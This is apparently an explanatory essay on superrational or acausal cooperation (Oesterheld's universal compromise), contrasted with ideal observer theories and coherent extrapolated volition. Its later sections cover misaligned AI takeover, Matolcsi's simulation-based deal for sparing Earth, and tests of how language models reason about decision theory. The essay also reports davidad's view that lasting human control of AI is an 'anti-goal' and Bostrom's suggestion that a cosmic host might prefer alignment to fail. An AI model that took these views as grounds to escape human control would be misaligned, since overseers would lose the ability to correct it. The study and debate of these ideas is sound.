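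davidad tries to connect the two kinds of agreement. He denies that human values are the foundation of ethics and appeals instead to the focal point of the acausal game, which he describes as a "mind-independent" attractor. He also expects people to reach the same point if they reflect on their values for long enough, even though the order of their reflections affects what they believe along the way. If he is right, then bargaining and reflection lead to the same place. But the focal point is independent only of particular minds, such as human ones. The minds in the largest coalition create it by choosing which worlds to simulate.

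A fact about the compromise also doesn't settle whether to follow it. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) raises a similar difficulty for realism. One community's word for what people should do applies to killing one person to save five, while another's applies to letting the five die. Both communities may know everything about the properties the two words refer to, and so agree about all the facts, yet still disagree about whether to kill the one. Similarly, an outsider could know exactly what the compromise recommends and still ask why she should do it. The participants could answer only by showing that it serves her own values, which it doesn't do for some outsiders.

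### Drescher and the Spanish egoist

Gary Drescher makes a stronger claim for superrationality in *Good and Real* (2006). Many philosophers accept David Hume's point that facts about how the world is do not by themselves imply how we ought to act. Drescher argues that superrational cooperation, which he calls subjunctive reciprocity, can connect the two and provide a basis for morality.

Superrationality resembles morality in that a superrational agent treats others as she would like similar reasoners to treat her, which Oesterheld compares to the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative. Such an agent may also have reason to help someone who can never return the favour. But Oesterheld denies that this derives an "ought" from an "is". The agent starts with an "ought" that comes from her existing values, and learns that she can serve those values better by adopting a compromise.

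Oesterheld imagines an egoist in 16th-century Spain, where the authorities punish people who don't conform to Catholicism. She cares only about herself, so she should behave as if she had purely Catholic goals. In a sense she has derived a new morality from her selfish aims, but Oesterheld suspects that philosophers who study the nature of morality would not be very excited by this. Her reasoning is about how to stay safe in Spain and gives her no evidence about whether Catholic morality is true. If she moved to a Protestant country, she would behave as a Protestant for the same reason.

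The comparison is a little unfair to the compromise. Because other people have power over her, the egoist obeys rules that ignore her interests, whereas a participant in the compromise adopts terms that give weight to her own values, and nobody can punish her for refusing. The compromise is therefore fairer than religious persecution, but this doesn't affect Oesterheld's main point that a goal can be useful to adopt without being correct.

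A defender of Drescher could reply that the starting point doesn't matter if every starting point leads to the same conclusion. An egoist, an artist and a utilitarian would all have reason to adopt the compromise, so perhaps the "ought" no longer depends on any of them. But this isn't true of every starting point, as the agent who cares only about her own galaxy shows. Even advice that suits almost everyone may still be only practical advice. Nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to stay alive, yet few people would call "stay alive" a moral truth for that reason. (Whether cooperation for one's own benefit deserves to be called morality at all is a further dispute.)

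### Constructivism as a middle description

Constructivists think that there are truths about what we ought to do, but that they depend on the standpoint of agents who make choices. According to Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, the central idea is that our practical commitments make normative claims true. Kantian and Humean constructivists disagree about how much all agents are committed to.

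Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard think that anyone who reasons about what to do is thereby committed to morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, this makes moral obligations binding on all rational beings, whatever their desires. The superrational argument can't establish that much, because it applies only to agents who want something that distant agents can provide.

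Street is a Humean constructivist. She thinks that what an agent ought to do follows from the agent's own values and the facts, and that reasoning alone commits the agent to very little. Ann, one of Street's imaginary agents, values counting blades of grass above everything else. On Street's view, Ann may not be making a mistake if she spends her life on this. But if Ann wants blades of grass counted everywhere, and distant agents who reason like her could count them with little effort, her own values give her a reason to help with their goals. She should then adopt the compromise, though she need not start caring about human welfare for its own sake.

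Humean constructivism fits the bargaining argument well. It explains how agents with completely different values could all have reason to pursue one goal, and why someone with nothing to gain has no such reason. It also allows for mistakes, since Ann could misjudge either what her values commit her to or what others want.

But if the participants' commitments don't determine the terms, constructivism can't determine them either. For example, the three cake players could all benefit from either the Nash solution or equal gains. If their commitments don't favour either rule, there is no truth about which share each ought to accept.

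## How the compromise differs from an ideal observer's verdict

Agents who cannot agree on the terms of a shared morality might leave them to an impartial judge. On an ideal-observer theory, an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. No such observer has to exist, because the theory needs only a fact about how one would react. Like the compromise, the observer's verdict considers many agents' interests and gives no preference to those nearby. Unlike the compromise, it does not depend on what anyone would agree to, and the observer can disapprove of a bargain that every participant has reason to accept.

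### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith developed an early version of the idea in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought we judge other people by imagining ourselves in their situation. We approve of their feelings if we then feel much as they do, and disapprove otherwise.

Judging ourselves is harder. In *The Impartial Spectator*, an extract from the book, Adam Smith argues that a person who grew up alone could no more judge his own character than see his own face, because we learn to see ourselves through other people's reactions. Once we have learned this, he says, we can divide ourselves into two people, one who judges and one whose conduct is judged.

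Real onlookers make unreliable judges because they may not know the facts or may have something at stake. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe gives the example of a boy whose mother praises a drawing his brother made. In time the boy wants praise only for his own drawings, and later he discounts even her praise for those, because she is his mother. Adam Smith thought that people want to deserve approval as well as receive it, so they come to imagine a well-informed spectator with no stake in the matter.

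It is unclear whether Adam Smith meant one spectator for everyone or one for each society. He noticed that manners admired in Russia would seem rude at the French court, but he also called the spectator "the representative of mankind". Ben-Moshe suggests that the spectator develops in two stages. A slaveholder might at first imagine a spectator who is fair among slaveholders and ignores the slaves. If he learns more about the slaves and imagines being in their place, he can come to imagine a spectator who counts them too. John Newton, who captained slave ships and later became an abolitionist, wrote about the trade in much this way. On this view, slavery would be wrong in every country, though manners could still vary between them.

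This way of reaching a universal standard depends on human sympathy. An intelligent species whose members never shared one another's feelings might not develop the idea of an impartial spectator, though it could still have reason to cooperate.

### Firth's observer and Hare's archangel

The philosopher Roderick Firth gave the theory its best-known modern form in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). To call an act right, on his analysis, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer has six traits:

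- omniscient about non-moral facts (if she also knew the moral facts, the definition would be circular)
- omnipercipient, meaning that she can vividly imagine all those facts, including how everyone involved feels
- disinterested, with no interests that favour particular people
- dispassionate, with no emotions such as jealousy or hatred towards particular people
- consistent in her reactions
- otherwise a normal human being

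Firth acknowledged that any plausible account of the ideal observer would be "a partial description of God", but he left out love and compassion. He explained that these virtues help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that come with them, and he had already listed those separately (quoted in Campbell 2018, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*).

Richard Brandt objected that ideal observers might disagree. He had studied the ethics of the Hopi, where adults let children play with captured birds so roughly that the birds often died. Brandt could find no factual belief that explained why this troubled him more than it troubled them. If the difference would remain under full information and impartiality, ideal observers might disagree about whether to condemn the game. Firth's definition refers to the reaction of *any* ideal observer, so the game would then be neither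 right nor wrong. Brandt defended a relativist version of the theory, in which the correct answer can differ between people.

R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) describes an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no bias in its own favour. Hare argued that anyone who fully knows what another person's situation is like must acquire a preference, as strong as that person's, about what should happen if he were in that situation himself. In one example, a driver wants to move someone's bicycle to make room for a car. If the driver fully understands the owner's wish to leave it there, he has both preferences and can weigh them as he would weigh two wishes of his own. The archangel does this for everyone and so chooses whatever satisfies preferences most overall, whereas Firth's observer has no such procedure and only reacts.

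### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a very powerful AI based on people's idealised wishes instead of an ideal judge's verdict. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. Similarly, under this proposal the AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together.

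People's extrapolated wishes might be unpredictable, contradictory, or so far from their present wishes that people today couldn't understand them. Yudkowsky wants the AI to give a wish less weight for each of these problems. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but it would not simply count votes, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't comprehend, the AI should keep people from destroying cheesecakes but not fill our lives with them. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop instead of guessing.

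Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives not being turned into paperclips as an example of a wish that nearly everybody might share. In the dialogue with tutor vals, davidad predicts that wishes extrapolated far enough to agree would no longer be recognisably human. If so, an AI following Yudkowsky's rules should be slow to act on them.

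### From one judge to many agents

Firth's ideal observer is a single judge who reacts to other people's interests from outside. Oesterheld's compromise has no such judge, and its participants keep their own goals. Each has to reason well about the others, but none has to become kinder or less self-interested. Yudkowsky's procedure also starts with many agents, but it changes them more, because it extrapolates their wish to be better people as well as their beliefs.

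Firth's definition of an ideal observer includes impartiality, so an observer who favoured her brother would not be ideal. Hare tries to derive impartiality from complete knowledge of other people's preferences. Harsanyi tries to derive it from ignorance, by imagining someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society. Yudkowsky obtains a kind of impartiality by including every living human. Participants in the compromise may start out as partial as they like, and they accept impartial terms because they can expect to lose by holding out for better ones. Their impartiality therefore extends only to others who can take part, while an ideal observer can also consider a child or an animal with nothing to offer.

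The two approaches also use information differently. More knowledge never makes Firth's observer a worse judge, but it can take away a participant's evidential reason to cooperate, as with the player in the letter game who met the postal worker. An omniscient agent would be in that position towards everyone, so unless she was updateless, she would have no evidential reason to cooperate at all. A participant most needs to know what others want, what they can do and how closely their reasoning resembles hers, and she doesn't need to feel what they feel.

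Another difference is that the participants in the compromise need to agree only on its terms. Observers with the traits Firth specifies are supposed to react alike, just as Michael Smith's fully rational agents were supposed to share desires. If the observers react differently, Firth's theory has no single answer. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI looks for agreement among people's extrapolated wishes and does not act where it finds none.

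### Ninety participants who want paperclips

Suppose 90 of 100 equally powerful participants want as many paperclips as possible, and the other 10 want as many happy lives as possible. Each participant controls one barren planet and one fertile planet. A barren planet can provide 3 trillion paperclips or 1 billion happy lives, and a fertile planet 1 trillion paperclips or 3 billion happy lives.

If they all pursue their own goals, the ninety make 360 trillion paperclips and the ten create 40 billion happy lives. Using every planet for one purpose would produce 400 trillion paperclips or 400 billion lives, so range normalisation treats a trillion paperclips and a billion lives as equal gains.

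With equal weights, a fertile planet adds 90 × 1 = 90 to the sum if it is used for paperclips and 10 × 3 = 30 if it supports lives. The difference is even larger for a barren planet. The participants therefore use every planet for paperclips, and the ten lose everything they had.

The result is different if the weights are chosen to give everyone the same gain. The ten use their barren planets for paperclips, and in return the ninety use ten of their fertile planets for happy lives. This replaces 10 billion lives with 30 trillion paperclips, and 10 trillion paperclips with 30 billion lives, so everyone gains 20 on their own scale.

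| Outcome | Paperclips (trillions) | Happy lives (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 360 | 40 |
| Equal weights | 400 | 0 |
| Equal gains | 380 | 60 |

Equal gains amount to counting each of the ten three times as heavily as each of the ninety. At exactly that ratio, the two uses of a fertile planet have equal weighted value, so the weights allow the exchange but don't determine its size, as with the cake players.

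An observer with Firth's traits could reject both results. She knows that the planets could support 400 billion happy lives, and she can imagine every one of them vividly. If the ninety are machines without feelings, they would feel no disappointment for her to weigh against those lives. Since she is otherwise a normal human being, she may well think it terrible to use most of the planets for paperclips, however many agents want paperclips. Her impartiality doesn't require her to approve of goals in proportion to the number of agents who hold them.

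Firth's traits don't guarantee this reaction either, because he left out compassion. Another observer with those traits might approve of the equal-gains exchange because everyone accepts it. Campbell's own theory is clearer because it defines the observer as benevolent and makes welfare the only thing that matters morally in itself. That observer would want all 400 billion lives. If Hare's archangel considered only the 100 participants, and their preferences were equally strong on the scale used here, it would choose paperclips everywhere.

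Yudkowsky's procedure covers only humans, so it was not meant for a case like this. If it did cover all 100, and the ninety still wanted paperclips after reflection, strong opposition from the ten might stop the AI from converting every planet. But the ten would probably be too few to get the AI to fill the planets with happy lives.

The observer's verdict may be better for welfare than the compromise, but the ninety have no reason of their own to follow it. If only the ten obeyed her, there would be 40 billion happy lives, compared with 60 billion under the equal-gains compromise. Someone who thinks the observer is right about morality could still have good reason to join the compromise, because it produces more of what she approves of.

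### Where each theory leaves the answer open

Philosophers disagree about which traits make an observer ideal. Jonathan Harrison thought the observer should not be dispassionate, since sympathy stirs the passions of Adam Smith's spectator. Brandt proposed that she needs only the relevant information, not omniscience. In a 1972 summary of the theory, Hare described an observer equally benevolent to everyone. Campbell points out that Hare cited only Firth, who had rejected that condition.

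Adding traits can make ideal observers agree, but the choice of traits may then decide the moral question in advance. A benevolent observer prefers happy lives to paperclips because she is defined as caring about happiness. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, describes a similar objection, that impartiality is itself a moral ideal and so cannot help explain what a moral ideal is. Ben-Moshe accepts that the theory assumes some commitment to impartiality, but replies that even slaveholders expect impartial treatment among themselves and need only learn that they extend it to too few people.

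Even if everyone accepted Firth's list, the observer's verdict would still depend on the rest of her character. The project described earlier would create a thousand happy lives and one miserable one. Two observers might imagine all those lives perfectly and favour nobody, yet one might find the misery unbearable while the other thought the happiness was worth it. Requiring the observer to be "otherwise normal" doesn't settle the disagreement, because both reactions are normal. Campbell replaces this requirement with "otherwise minimal", so that the observer has no more psychology than her other traits require. That removes differences of temperament but makes the verdict depend even more on benevolence.

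Philosophers disagree about whether all ideal observers would reach the same verdict. According to Taliaferro, Thomas Carson developed a version of ideal observer theory in which observers can disagree, while Taliaferro himself had earlier found no reason to expect disagreement. Carson also described an intermediate position, in which moral questions have objective answers only where all ideal observers would agree.

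The compromise depends on how the participants' values are weighted and on who takes part. The 100 participants could create no happy lives under equal weights, 48 billion under the Nash solution or 60 billion under equal gains. Under equal weights, they would create none if 76 of them loved paperclips, but if 74 did, they would use every fertile planet for happy lives and create 300 billion. Firth's observer could give the same verdict in both cases, since two more lovers of paperclips need not change what she thinks of happy lives.

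More knowledge would help with some of this, such as how many participants want paperclips, which is a fact even if nobody can find it out. But no similar discovery would show which normal temperament an ideal observer ought to have, or which weighting rule the participants ought to choose if their reasoning does not settle it.

### Enoch's question

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why anyone should prefer idealised reactions to actual ones. We trust a watch more when it is working properly because it then tracks the time, which does not depend on the watch. A moral realist can likewise trust a well-informed judge more because the judge is better at tracking independent moral facts. An ideal-observer theorist can't give this reason, because on that theory the observer's reactions determine what is right rather than track it. Enoch suspected that philosophers idealise mainly to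 avoid the embarrassing results of using people's actual reactions.

Ben-Moshe answers by appealing to how people already justify moral judgments. We start with other people's approval, discover that some of them are ignorant or biased, and look for approval free of these faults. Enoch had considered a similar reply. He conceded that we discount the opinion of someone who praises lifelong solitude without appreciating what it would be like, but argued that moral discussion also aims at objective truth, an aim that realism explains better. In a debate about people's own good, Sobel instead defended idealising on the grounds that it gives a person a more accurate idea of what an option would be like for her. Enoch disputed this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

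A related question is why a person should care what an imaginary observer thinks. Taliaferro notes that someone making a moral judgment need not care about the observer's reactions. Adam Smith answered that people want to deserve approval. That may be true of most humans, but a paperclip maximiser could keep making paperclips even if it knew exactly what the observer would say.

Superrational cooperation offers a better answer for the agents it covers. If a lover of paperclips asks why she should use a fertile planet for happy lives, the other cooperators can tell her that doing so is evidence that distant agents will make more paperclips for her. This gives her a reason even if she doesn't care about an ideal observer's approval. They can also explain, much as a moral realist can, why good reasoning matters. Whether a policy serves her goals does not depend on whether she thinks it does,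 and better information and clearer thinking help her find out.

Enoch's question arises again if the compromise counts idealised preferences. The woman who asked for the poisoned water has an obvious reason to want others to correct her mistake. It is less clear why she should want them to serve values that she rejects now but would hold after years of moral argument. Oesterheld proposes idealising her values only in ways she would approve of, which gives her a reason. But if she approves of very little reflection, her values enter the compromise almost unchanged.

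As with the Spanish egoist, having a reason to follow the compromise doesn't show that its recommendations are right. Suppose the ninety could make slightly more paperclips by a method that poisons the wild animals on their fertile planets, and none of the 100 participants cares about animals. The participants would have no reason to object. An observer might condemn the poisoning if she could imagine it as vividly as the animals felt it, but the participants could then ask Enoch's question about her.

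## What the claim implies for an AI's goals

Oesterheld concludes that the goals an AI starts with matter even if every superintelligence eventually serves the same compromise, because those goals help determine what the compromise is. In that case, a machine built to make paperclips and one built to reduce suffering would both reason their way into the pact and then pursue the same weighted sum. Oesterheld argues that it still doesn't follow that engineers would only need to make sure an AI reasons well.

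### Different final goals, one adopted goal

The inference appears to conflict with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, a machine won't come to care about people just by becoming more intelligent. In the dialogue between tutor vals and davidad, davidad recalls that AI did not worry him 14 years earlier because he expected minds to tend towards valuing something like sophistication. He changed his mind after the Go program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. He concluded from the match that a machine could have great strategic skill without any wisdom, which made a machine devoted to paperclips seem more plausible to him.

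The thesis and the universal compromise are compatible because the thesis concerns what a machine wants for its own sake, while the compromise is something it adopts to get more of what it already wants. A paperclip maximiser in the pact might protect young civilisations for millions of years, but only because it expects distant machines to make paperclips in return. (Alexander's machines do change their final goals, but each agrees to this for the sake of the goal it started with.)

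The thesis also covers only which combinations are possible, so it leaves open how common each one is. Bostrom points out that we know little about how attempts at alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, fail. Perhaps nearly all failures, in every civilisation, produce AIs with the same unintended goal. Most superintelligences would then agree without bargaining, and their shared goal might have nothing to do with morality.

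### Why the first goal still matters

Some AIs may never cooperate with other universes. A machine that starts with causal decision theory can bind its own future choices and still have no reason to cooperate with distant civilisations. Oesterheld adds that an AI might fail to infer that other universes exist, never think of cooperating with them, or not care what happens there. Any of these AIs would pursue its original goal. If an AI's creators think there is a 40% chance that it won't cooperate, they should expect a 40% chance that its original goal alone will decide what happens in their part of the universe.

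An AI that does join the pact adds its goal to those that all the members pursue. In a pact of 1,000 equally powerful AIs, each one's original goal gets 0.1% of the weight. All 1,000 AIs give it that weight, so the total equals the full weight of one AI. Oesterheld concludes that giving an AI the right values is as effective as it would be without the pact, and possibly more so because of the gains from trade.

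Oesterheld is not certain of this. If every AI ended up wanting paperclips, the AIs might still recognise that other values had all the power before they existed, and give those values some weight. An updateless AI might reason this way if it started its bargain from a time when its makers were still in charge, but so far there is no reason for it to choose that starting point. Oesterheld describes the idea as an intuition rather than an argument and doesn't think it should affect anyone's priorities.

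### Choices that many creators share

The 0.1% figure also leaves out what one creator's decision indicates about the decisions of others. Suppose Ada leads an AI project and must decide whether to delay the launch to check her machine's goals. Ada and 299 other creators who reason much as she does made 300 of the 1,000 AIs in the pact. These 300 AIs will want as many happy lives as possible if their creators take care, and as many paperclips as possible if they don't. Of the other 700 AIs, 300 want happy lives and 400 want paperclips.

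| Which of the 300 creators take care | AIs that want happy lives | AIs that want paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 |
| Ada alone | 301 | 699 |
| All 300 | 600 | 400 |

Suppose the AIs all have equal weight, and any planet can provide paperclips or happy lives equally well. If each extra planet is worth as much as the last, the pact will make only paperclips if nobody takes care or only Ada does, and only happy lives if all 300 do. The change is less abrupt if returns diminish. With logarithmic utilities, like those in the example of the merged paperclip and thumbtack machine, happy lives get 30% of the resources in the first case, 30.1% in the second, and 60% in the third.

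The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If Ada's decision to take care raises the probability that each of the other 299 will do so by 20 percentage points, she should expect about 61 more AIs that want happy lives (1 + 0.2 × 299). That is about 6% of the total weight instead of 0.1%.

Anyone who accepts the evidential argument for the pact should also accept this kind of evidence about what goes into it, though a causal decision theorist would say that Ada controls only her own AI. In an earlier paper that Oesterheld quotes, Bostrom similarly suggested that building our AI so that it can trade with others may increase the probability that other civilisations do the same.

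By the same reasoning, an AI's creators have less reason to fight over which human values it should have. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* (2023), a draft of the post on "universe-wide" values, considers two factions competing for influence. If a supporter of faction A puts her effort into something both factions want, she has evidence that supporters of faction B are doing the same on planets where the positions are reversed. Faction A loses a little influence on her planet, gains some elsewhere, and benefits from the shared project in both places. One such project is preventing an AI from acquiring a goal that neither faction wants.

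### Whether the pact would protect people nearby

A misaligned AI could join the pact and still do little for the people around it. It would use its resources wherever they added most to the weighted sum, in which the inhabitants of one planet would count for very little.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that decision theory would not save humanity from a misaligned AI. A paperclip maximiser cooperates when this gets it more paperclips, and the people who built it by mistake usually have nothing to offer. They could promise to release it only if it would treat them well afterwards, but they would need to be able to tell whether it would. If they understood the machine that well, they could probably build an aligned one in the first place.

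Distant agents might reward the AI for sparing its makers. *Implications of ECL* mentions that a cooperative AI might give humanity a solar system to live in instead of killing everyone. For this to happen, some distant agents would have to care more about preserving civilisations like ours than about anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources.

A reviewer of *acausal normalcy* doubts that an AI would be nice to humans even if it followed widely shared norms. A machine with little to fear from others has less reason to treat them well. Humans may not be advanced enough to count, or our treatment of animals may already have marked us as defectors whom others are free to exploit. Critch himself says that acausal normalcy doesn't solve the problem of preventing human extinction or a comparable disaster (existential safety) or make it less important.

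#### Paying an AI to spare Earth

Matolcsi (2024) replies to Soares in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose some civilisations succeed at alignment and later control a large part of the universe. They could run many realistic simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, and watch what each misaligned AI does when it takes over. If it promptly commits to leaving people free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before committing, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

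A misaligned AI in the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. If r is the probability that it is in a simulation, sparing Earth is better when 10r is greater than 1 − r, which means r is greater than 1/11, or about 9%.

Soares had already objected to a similar proposal, partly because successful civilisations might be extremely rare. If humanity's success depended on 75 quantum events, each with even odds, only about one in 38 sextillion branches of the world would succeed. The survivors could hardly secure a single star for the others, even if they offered all their matter in exchange. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so low, and sees no reason to calculate them from the present instead of from 200 years ago, when history could still have gone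 many other ways.

Soares also thought the survivors would struggle to guess what a failed AI wanted, and would probably prefer to use their resources on themselves. Matolcsi answers that the AI can use its ten planets for almost anything it likes, so nobody has to guess. The scheme also uses such a small fraction of the universe that a few willing people could provide it.

Even if this works, it saves only Earth. The AI takes the rest of the reachable universe, and many people could still die during the takeover. Matolcsi concedes that someone who wants the greatest total happiness should reject the exchange, because it uses several planets in one world to save one in another. The AI spares people because it expects to be better off, not because it has come to share anyone's morality, and it would have no reason to spare them if nobody offered it anything in return.

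### Loading the compromise or letting the AI find it

Oesterheld describes two ways an AI's creators could act on the argument for a universal compromise. They could make the compromise the AI's goal, or they could make sure that the AI reasons correctly about decision theory and let it reach the compromise by itself.

For the first option, the creators could instruct the AI to identify the superrational agents in its model of the world, work out their goals and combine them. The creators wouldn't need a list of what distant beings want. Oesterheld thinks this would be about as hard to specify as having an AI work out and combine the goals of humans. It might be easier, since "superrational agent" may have a shorter definition than "human".

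An AI with this goal might not do what most people want. Oesterheld imagines a distant civilisation of billions of happy, law-abiding beings who make art and enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures each year. Many humans who care about distant aliens at all would condemn this, and distant beings might likewise condemn our treatment of animals. An AI that served the compromise might therefore end practices that an AI with present human values would continue.

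The main danger of the first option is that any mistake in the argument becomes part of the AI's goal. If superrational cooperation doesn't work, the AI will serve aliens who do nothing for us in return. With the second option, the AI can correct its creators' mistakes about the compromise, or abandon it if the argument fails. Oesterheld thinks work on the second option could be among the most effective ways to do good, partly because so few people study decision theory or how to build it into AI systems. The creators would still have to give the AI good values, since it would bring those values to the compromise.

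In case an AI's creators fail to give it their values, Oesterheld suggests a backup goal that leaves plenty of room for trade. Other civilisations could then still benefit from cooperating with the AI, and so, indirectly, could its creators' values. Creators could also concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes. This would serve many participants, because people who disagree about the ideal future mostly agree in opposing war, suffering and extinction.

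#### When AIs should think about cooperation

Teaching an AI decision theory too early could be harmful. *Implications of ECL* points out that an AI that learned too much about other civilisations could lose its evidential reason to cooperate with them. AIs might also enter a commitment race, in which each hurries to bind itself before the others to get better terms, which could leave everyone worse off. Finnveden therefore suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent. Creators who chose Oesterheld's second option would then have to decide when the AI was ready.

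Finnveden also asks whether we should care about the goals of distant misaligned AIs. If our decisions correlate with theirs, an AI takeover on Earth would be slightly less bad, because the AI that took over might promote values that some of those distant AIs share. But Finnveden would be surprised if this correlation gave a random AI's values more than half the weight of our own, and thinks preventing a takeover would remain at least half as valuable as it seemed before.

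Cooperation might have a larger effect on the value of other work, such as ensuring that a misaligned AI treats alien civilisations well. Finnveden estimates that cooperation could make this work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. It is much harder to tell how to change a misaligned AI to benefit distant AIs, and trying might do more harm than good.

#### A small concern for shared goods

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a reason to care about even an AI's minor goals. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. In its main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values simulations of herself 1,000 times as much as a shared good, such as happy civilisations, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. If they all use their galaxies for the shared good, each gives up one galaxy's worth of simulations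 and gains a million galaxies' worth of the shared good, which makes her 1,000 times better off by her own standards.

Ordinarily, each owner would hope to keep her galaxy for herself while the others used theirs for the shared good. Evidential cooperation removes this temptation, since keeping her galaxy is evidence that the others will keep theirs. An AI that cared mostly about paperclips and only slightly about happy lives might likewise devote everything to happy lives, if enough correlated agents also valued happy lives but not paperclips. Forethought infers that how much agents care about shared goods may matter less than what those goods are. The shared goods could be worthless or even cruel.

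This result depends on the agents' preferences. Someone who always spends a fixed share of her resources on each good won't spend more on the shared one just because cooperation gets her more of it for the same resources. The gain is also smaller if the agents who correlate with her tend to want the same private goods, and the report's writers disagree about how often they would.

### Cosmic citizens and human control

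Bostrom recommends designing any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that follows whatever norms the most powerful beings in the cosmos support and pursues its own purposes only as far as those norms allow. He compares us to a traveller who shares a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open. She may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if she is strong enough to shut it. Likewise, if the established rule is one vote per unit of energy, we should not insist on one vote per civilisation just because that seems fair to us.

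According to Bostrom, the cosmic host may care more about how cooperative an AI is than about what it wants. A cooperative AI would need a suitable decision theory, and it would help if limited resources could largely satisfy its goals. Human values seem to have this property, because most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. If misaligned AIs tend to have competing goals that no amount of resources can satisfy, the host may want us to solve alignment. But if nearly all misaligned AIs have the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such machines, it may prefer that we fail to solve alignment.

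In that case, a good cosmic citizen would help spread a goal that no civilisation had intended. There is also a practical difficulty, because nobody can follow cosmic norms without knowing what they are, as *What can we say about the cosmic host* notes. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at discovering them, and thinks the host may want us to build one partly for this reason. The host might then accept a short pause to check that the machine was safe, but object to a delay that could become permanent.

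davidad opposes lasting human control more directly. He considers it an "anti-goal" for recognisably human systems to keep control of the part of the universe we can reach. He still wants AIs to start from human culture, but not to be limited to it. He would have people describe good character to an AI in ordinary language, and then let that AI reward good behaviour during training and improve its own judgement as it goes. He expects this to lead to the good faster than training in which humans check each round.

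This plan depends on davidad's view that minds that reflect long enough will converge. He thinks today's language models have learned enough from human writing to be in the right "basin", a region from which further reflection leads to the same good values. Even so, he puts the remaining risk at 5–8% and considers that unacceptable. If he is wrong about the basin, people who had given up control could not correct the result.

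Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, also refers to a "privileged basin of consensus". Anthropic hopes that Claude's ethics will grow and that Claude will help people where it understands more than they do. It writes, "We don't want to force Claude's ethics to fit our own flaws and mistakes". A consensus of this kind would come from moral growth, whereas participants in Oesterheld's compromise can keep their original values. davidad approves of much of the constitution but wants Anthropic to take a position on what morality is, which the company mostly avoids doing. One advantage of this neutrality is that Claude's ethics don't depend on whether the argument for acausal cooperation is sound.

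### How language models reason about cooperation

Oesterheld's second option requires an AI to reason well about decision theory, which researchers have begun to test in language models. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models that scored better on decision theory questions and on general ability tests were more likely to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. By June 2025, every major model gave that answer, according to *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*.

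A later test, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, gave models from early 2026 a second puzzle, the smoking lesion. In this puzzle a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. A causal theorist who enjoys smoking will smoke. A simple evidential theorist will not, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene. The models took one box and also chose to smoke, a combination that neither theory recommends. It does fit functional decision theory, since the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent reasons and the gene does not. (It also fits a more careful evidential theorist, who has already noticed her desire to smoke and so learns nothing new by acting on it.)

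These answers are some evidence that capable AIs would accept superrational cooperation. But Newcomb's problem is famous, so the models may be repeating a common answer from their training data. They might also act differently if their choice had real consequences.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in which the language model Kimi played for points against a copy of itself. Each player could give up one point to give the other two. If both cooperated, each gained one point, and if both defected, neither gained anything. If only one cooperated, it lost one point and the other gained two. After reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, Kimi favoured causal decision theory more than before.

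With these payoffs, an evidential reasoner cooperates if doing so raises the probability that the copy cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. A copy that always makes the same choice easily meets this condition. But defecting earns one point more than cooperating against any given move by the copy. If the training in effect compared Kimi's moves while treating the copy's move as fixed, it would have rewarded defection, which may explain the result. A developer could accidentally train an AI to abandon the pact this way.

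Another project from 2026, *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, tested whether written principles could make models favour cosmic norms. Each model had a constitution in its prompt and chose what to do in 30 scenarios, usually three times each. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, lists versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT, Qwen, Kimi and OLMo among the models tested. Of the leading commercial models, only Gemini was easy to steer. It was still easy to steer when the constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept little more than updateless decision theory. Anthropic's models kept returning to answers that put local human interests first, and OpenAI's to answers that focused on suffering.

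With only three answers per scenario, small differences between the models mean little. Still, AIs from a single planet, all trained largely on human writing, responded to the same principles in three different ways. This is slight evidence against the idea that intelligent machines will easily reach one compromise. But the companies may have trained their models to resist such instructions to different degrees. A superintelligence that worked out the argument itself might also respond differently from a model that read it in a prompt.
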